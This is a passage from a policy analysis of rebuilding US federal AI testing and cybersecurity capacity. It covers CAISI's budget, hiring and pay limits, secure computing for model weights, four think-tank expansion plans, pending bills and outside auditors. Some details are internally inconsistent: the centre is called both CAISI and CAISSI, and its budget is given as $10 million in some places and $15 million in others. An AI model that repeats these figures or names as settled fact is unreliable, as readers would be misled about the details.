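Other disagreements would remain. Mullin and Bacon could agree on how many small utilities had lost federal help and still disagree about whether Washington should provide it. Someone who thinks officials should never contact a social media company about lawful speech won't change their mind because the work cost only $2 million. One good or bad example may not persuade people who trust companies' promises or people who want the government to check them.

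Supporters and critics of the cuts may also disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for lower spending. Congress cut CISA's funding by about $300 million for fiscal 2026. If a major attack on infrastructure would cost $10 billion (an invented figure), the cut would save money overall only if it raised the yearly chance of such an attack by less than three percentage points. This calculation ignores smaller attacks and everything else CISA does. Neither side has published a credible estimate of that increase. Even if they agreed on one, a cautious person might spend more than $300 million a year to avoid the added risk, because a long water or power outage could kill people as well as cost money.

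## What would rebuilding take?

Making CAISI large enough for its tasks would probably cost between $50 million and $155 million a year, judging by plans from four think tanks. Congress gives it $10 million. The sums are small for the federal government, and Republicans and Democrats both support giving CAISI more. Getting the money would take less time than finding experts who can get a security clearance and will accept a government salary, or building computers secure enough to hold a company's unreleased model. Rebuilding CISA is a separate and more expensive job, which these plans mostly leave out.

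### Money from Congress

Congress usually sets up an office and caps its funding in one law, then provides the money in another. It has never passed the first kind of law for CAISI, so the center depends on what Congress sets aside for it within NIST's budget each year.

That budget is late. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill that funds the Commerce Department in May 2026 on a party-line vote, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of its version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. When a budget is late, temporary laws normally keep offices at the previous year's funding level, so CAISSI may have to wait for the extra $17 million that Trump requested.

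Trump also wants to shrink the rest of NIST. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts NIST's current budget at $1.85 billion, Trump's request at $854 million, and the House bill at $1.3 billion. Earmarks, which fund projects chosen by individual members of Congress, account for part of the difference. Excluding them, NIST's budget would fall about 28 percent under Trump's request and 14 percent under the House bill.

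IFP suggests expanding CAISI with money NIST already has, noting that NIST's leaders can reallocate roughly 70 percent of a $1.1 billion research account. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to the $84 million IFP recommends would take about 9 percent of that flexible money. This is harder to carry out now because other NIST laboratories would have to give up the money while absorbing cuts of their own. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which could buy equipment but is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

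### Hiring rules and pay

Hiring rules are a smaller obstacle for AI specialists than for most federal employees. Until 2028, OPM is letting agencies hire directly for AI jobs, without most of the usual ranking of applicants. Mahmood thinks it's harder to attract good candidates than to choose between them.

Low pay is a large part of the problem. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 paid $164,000, while in November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. Agencies can add a bonus of 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with OPM's approval, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. The government could therefore match the lower part of OpenAI's range in cash. Paying more would require an exemption called critical position pay, which OPM could extend to some AI jobs.

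Higher salaries wouldn't cost much in total because CAISSI is small. Mahmood puts its staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees. Paying 30 people $370,000 instead of $164,000 would cost about $6 million more a year before benefits. CAISSI couldn't afford that on a $10 million budget, but it could with the budget in any of the four plans if the pay rules allowed it.

Shares may be a bigger obstacle to recruiting than salaries. Ethics rules can require people who join the government to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and someone who leaves a fast-growing company early may give up more in shares than in pay. Mahmood proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. He wants Congress to provide $100 million for a version at the Pentagon. Reservists could build testing software or train staff, but an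 OpenAI employee in the reserve shouldn't judge a model from OpenAI or one of its competitors.

Mahmood also wants each agency to be able to hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon already can. Twenty experts could nearly double CAISI's staff, though it might have to share them with the rest of the Commerce Department.

### Clearances and willingness to return

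Clearances would also slow CAISSI's growth, since CISA typically takes six to 12 months to hire someone who doesn't have one. If CAISSI got a large budget in January 2027 and made its offers by that summer, many new employees might not get access to classified material until 2028. They could start earlier on unclassified tests, which are most of what CAISSI does, so the delay would matter most for work on weapons.

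Nobody appears to have measured how many former employees would come back. The accusations of censorship and the quick removal of a CAISSI director may deter people who have other options. Some former CISA staff now have better pay and shorter hours, which may also keep them from returning. The strong early interest in the Tech Force suggests that people at the start of their careers are more willing to join.

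White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wants experts to come "for tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Temporary postings could work well for testing models, because someone fresh from an AI company knows the latest techniques. They would be less suited to CISA's regional advisers, whose work depends on long relationships.

### Secure computers and access to models

Some tests require a copy of a model's weights, and a government office that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by hostile states. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. At an assumed $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, a small part of the $155 million to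 $275 million the plan allows for setting up the centre.

Securing the facility would be the hard part. The memo cites research by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough. Engineers would therefore have to solve new problems before they could finish the building, which makes its cost and completion date uncertain. Without such a facility, the government couldn't safely hold a model's weights, and its testers would have to work on the company's own systems or query the model from outside.

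The government has little secure computing to spare. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, bought 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. Mahmood wants secure data centres with at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months, but those would serve the whole military and the intelligence agencies.

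The Federation wanted its centre to reach full capacity by early 2027. Under its schedule, CAISSI would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the first six months, start construction after 12 to 18 months, and reach full capacity later. If work began in January 2027, it would reach full capacity in mid-2028 at the earliest. Borrowing computers is the most useful part of the plan in the short run, because CAISSI could do it without waiting for a new building.

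Better computers won't help the government test a model if its developer refuses to share it. Egan and colleagues want the White House science office and CAISSI to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and reporting, to be used only if voluntary cooperation fails. One possible legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which the government used for 17 industry studies between 2018 and 2024, but the powers that lapsed in 2025 would have to be in force again. Egan and colleagues also want Congress to protect AI company employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte, both Republicans, introduced a bill to do this in May 2025, but it had made no progress by November.

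### Four plans for a larger testing centre

| Plan | CAISSI's main tasks | Cost per year | Multiple of $10 million | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Test for catastrophic risks, warn the president in emergencies, research AI safety | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 6.7 to 15.5 | New law giving its director a formal advisory role; review of other powers |
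| IFP | Carry out the AI Action Plan: tests, standards, monitoring | $26 million (basic) or $84 million (full) | 2.6 or 8.4 | Existing authority, with more money |
| Egan and colleagues at CNAS | Lead federal work on AI risks | $59.2 million | 5.9 | Voluntary agreements, with a compulsory system in reserve |
| Mahmood at the America First Policy Institute | Help agencies and companies, forecast, test, set standards | $50–100 million | 5 to 10 | New law that defines its mission |

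The Federation's centre would cost roughly 7 to 15 times as much a year as CAISI gets now. Over five years, including set-up, it would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion, compared with $50 million for CAISI at its current rate. The estimate for the centre is slightly high, because the centre would take time to reach full size.

IFP's full plan would cost $84 million a year, which is within the Federation's range for yearly costs, but it does not include a building like the Federation's. IFP assumes that the money would pay for about 185 people and that computing would cost only about $6 million. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, almost twice the $13.7 million for running the tests and monitoring the field. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, so staff could later move from building tests to running them. That is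 probably too optimistic, because the mathematics tests in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment could no longer tell the best models apart.

All four plans would build on the existing centre instead of starting a new agency. Mahmood's institute is close to the administration, while the Federation of American Scientists published a plan for AI warnings that relied on Biden's reporting rules. Yet both want Congress to establish CAISSI in law, increase its funding at least fivefold and make it easier to hire experts. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

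The Federation and Mahmood disagree more about how much power CAISSI should have. The Federation wants its director to be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, able to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. It also wants the White House to consider whether CAISSI needs the power to demand evidence after an accident. Mahmood would keep company reports voluntary and confidential, require a quarterly report to national security leaders, and forbid CAISSI to work on diversity programmes. He also wants CAISSI to be a "front door" through which companies ask the government for help, for example with deregulation. That role could make it harder for CAISSI to give the same companies bad news about their models.

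Kratsios favours a narrower role for CAISI. In January 2026 he called putting the centre into law an "important part" of the administration's AI agenda, but said it should focus on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A law based on this view might make the centre's position more secure without enabling it to test many more models.

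Egan and colleagues have the broadest plan. They also want a White House working group on AI and national security, regular exercises with AI companies, and reviews after serious incidents. These measures would cost little compared with a secure data centre, but each needs officials with time to spare. That includes officials at CISA, whose response plans Egan and colleagues want updated with the companies' help.

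### Bills in Congress

| Bill | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Establish CAISSI in law, with $20 million a year | Cleared committee unanimously in summer 2026; no floor vote by 17 September |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Establish CAISSI in law; make it easier to hire AI experts | Introduced 26 February 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Require developers to report incidents and accept outside reviews | Introduced 23 July 2026; under revision |
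| American AI Security Act (House) | Require the NSA to review powerful models before release | Introduced 10 November 2026 |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (House) | Create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber and AI incidents | Introduced November 2026 |
| BRIDGE AI Act (House) | Test a programme to bring outside AI experts into CISA | Introduced November 2026 |
| Homeland Security funding for fiscal 2027 (Senate) | Give CISA about $2.68 billion | Proposal released 12 November 2026 |

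Any of these that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to start again.

The first bill has the widest support but would allow CAISSI less money than Trump has requested. It grew out of a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have allowed $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In committee, Obernolte proposed returning to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what CAISSI would need. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. The bill also orders a study of moving CAISSI out of NIST.

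Broad support has not led to a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces of his draft for a floor vote in December. The Senate bill also has sponsors from both parties, and an earlier version cleared committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

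The American AI Security Act would give the government the strongest powers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the NSA missed the deadline. An understaffed NSA might therefore miss the deadline, allowing a dangerous model to be released. The reviews would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, for which the NSA would need experts from other agencies.

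Two of the Republican bills would replace lost federal capacity. The ROOT CAUSE Act's board would do much of the work of the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the administration dismissed, and would explicitly cover AI. It could recommend changes but not enforce them, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The BRIDGE AI Act would let CISA bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies.

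The Senate's funding proposal would help CISA most directly. It would add about $77 million to this year's budget, roughly a quarter of what Congress cut for fiscal 2026. More than $60 million would go to hiring for critical jobs. Assuming each employee costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for about 300 people, half the number Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants to hire. The proposal also calls for at least ten regional offices and a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory. These targets are easier to check than the requirement in last year's bill that CISA keep "sufficient" staff.

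### What the new Congress may try

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide in the House, said on 2 December that the new majority would look at reversing cuts to federal agencies and try to speed up hiring of cybersecurity professionals, MeriTalk reported. She did not give a figure or name a bill.

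Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would require more incident reporting, as well as audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over some of their work. Members of both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents as they happen.

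The Democrats will still need some Republican support, since most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump can veto bills that pass. They have more influence over spending, because Congress has to pass funding laws every year, and they can demand the staffing plans that CISA has not published. But extra money will help only if the administration uses it to hire people.

### Could others do the work?

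Outside auditors could take over many routine tests. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates support third-party audits. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have CAISSI license the auditors, though developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' advice. The government would still need people to decide who is qualified, look for conflicts of interest and repeat some tests. An auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient, and only someone able to run the same tests would notice. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

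Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see a model during training, when it is easier to change. If CAISI sent two people to each of the five developers it has agreements with, that would take between a third and half of its staff. Independent organisations could supply the evaluators instead, but a few officials would still have to choose them, receive their warnings and decide what to do. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so someone would have to rotate the evaluators and check their reports.

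National laboratories and similar centres can do work that ordinary contractors can't, because the government gives them access to secret data. Egan and colleagues count 44 federally funded research centres, including a cybersecurity centre that the non-profit MITRE runs for the Commerce Department. They think such centres should add to the government's own expertise, not replace it. An official who doesn't understand biological weapons might pay a laboratory to test whether an AI model can explain how a disease spreads, when the useful test is whether it can solve the problems that stopped real weapons programmes. The government needs at least one specialist of its own in each field to write such contracts and judge the results.

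The British institute, which is much larger than CAISI, already tests American models. In September 2025 the two governments agreed to deepen the partnership between their institutes. The US could leave more of the routine testing to Britain and use its own staff for questions that depend on American secrets. It would still need people who can read the British results critically, repeat the most important tests and explain the findings to the officials who decide what to do. The arrangement would also depend on American companies continuing to give a foreign government early access to their models, which they do by choice.
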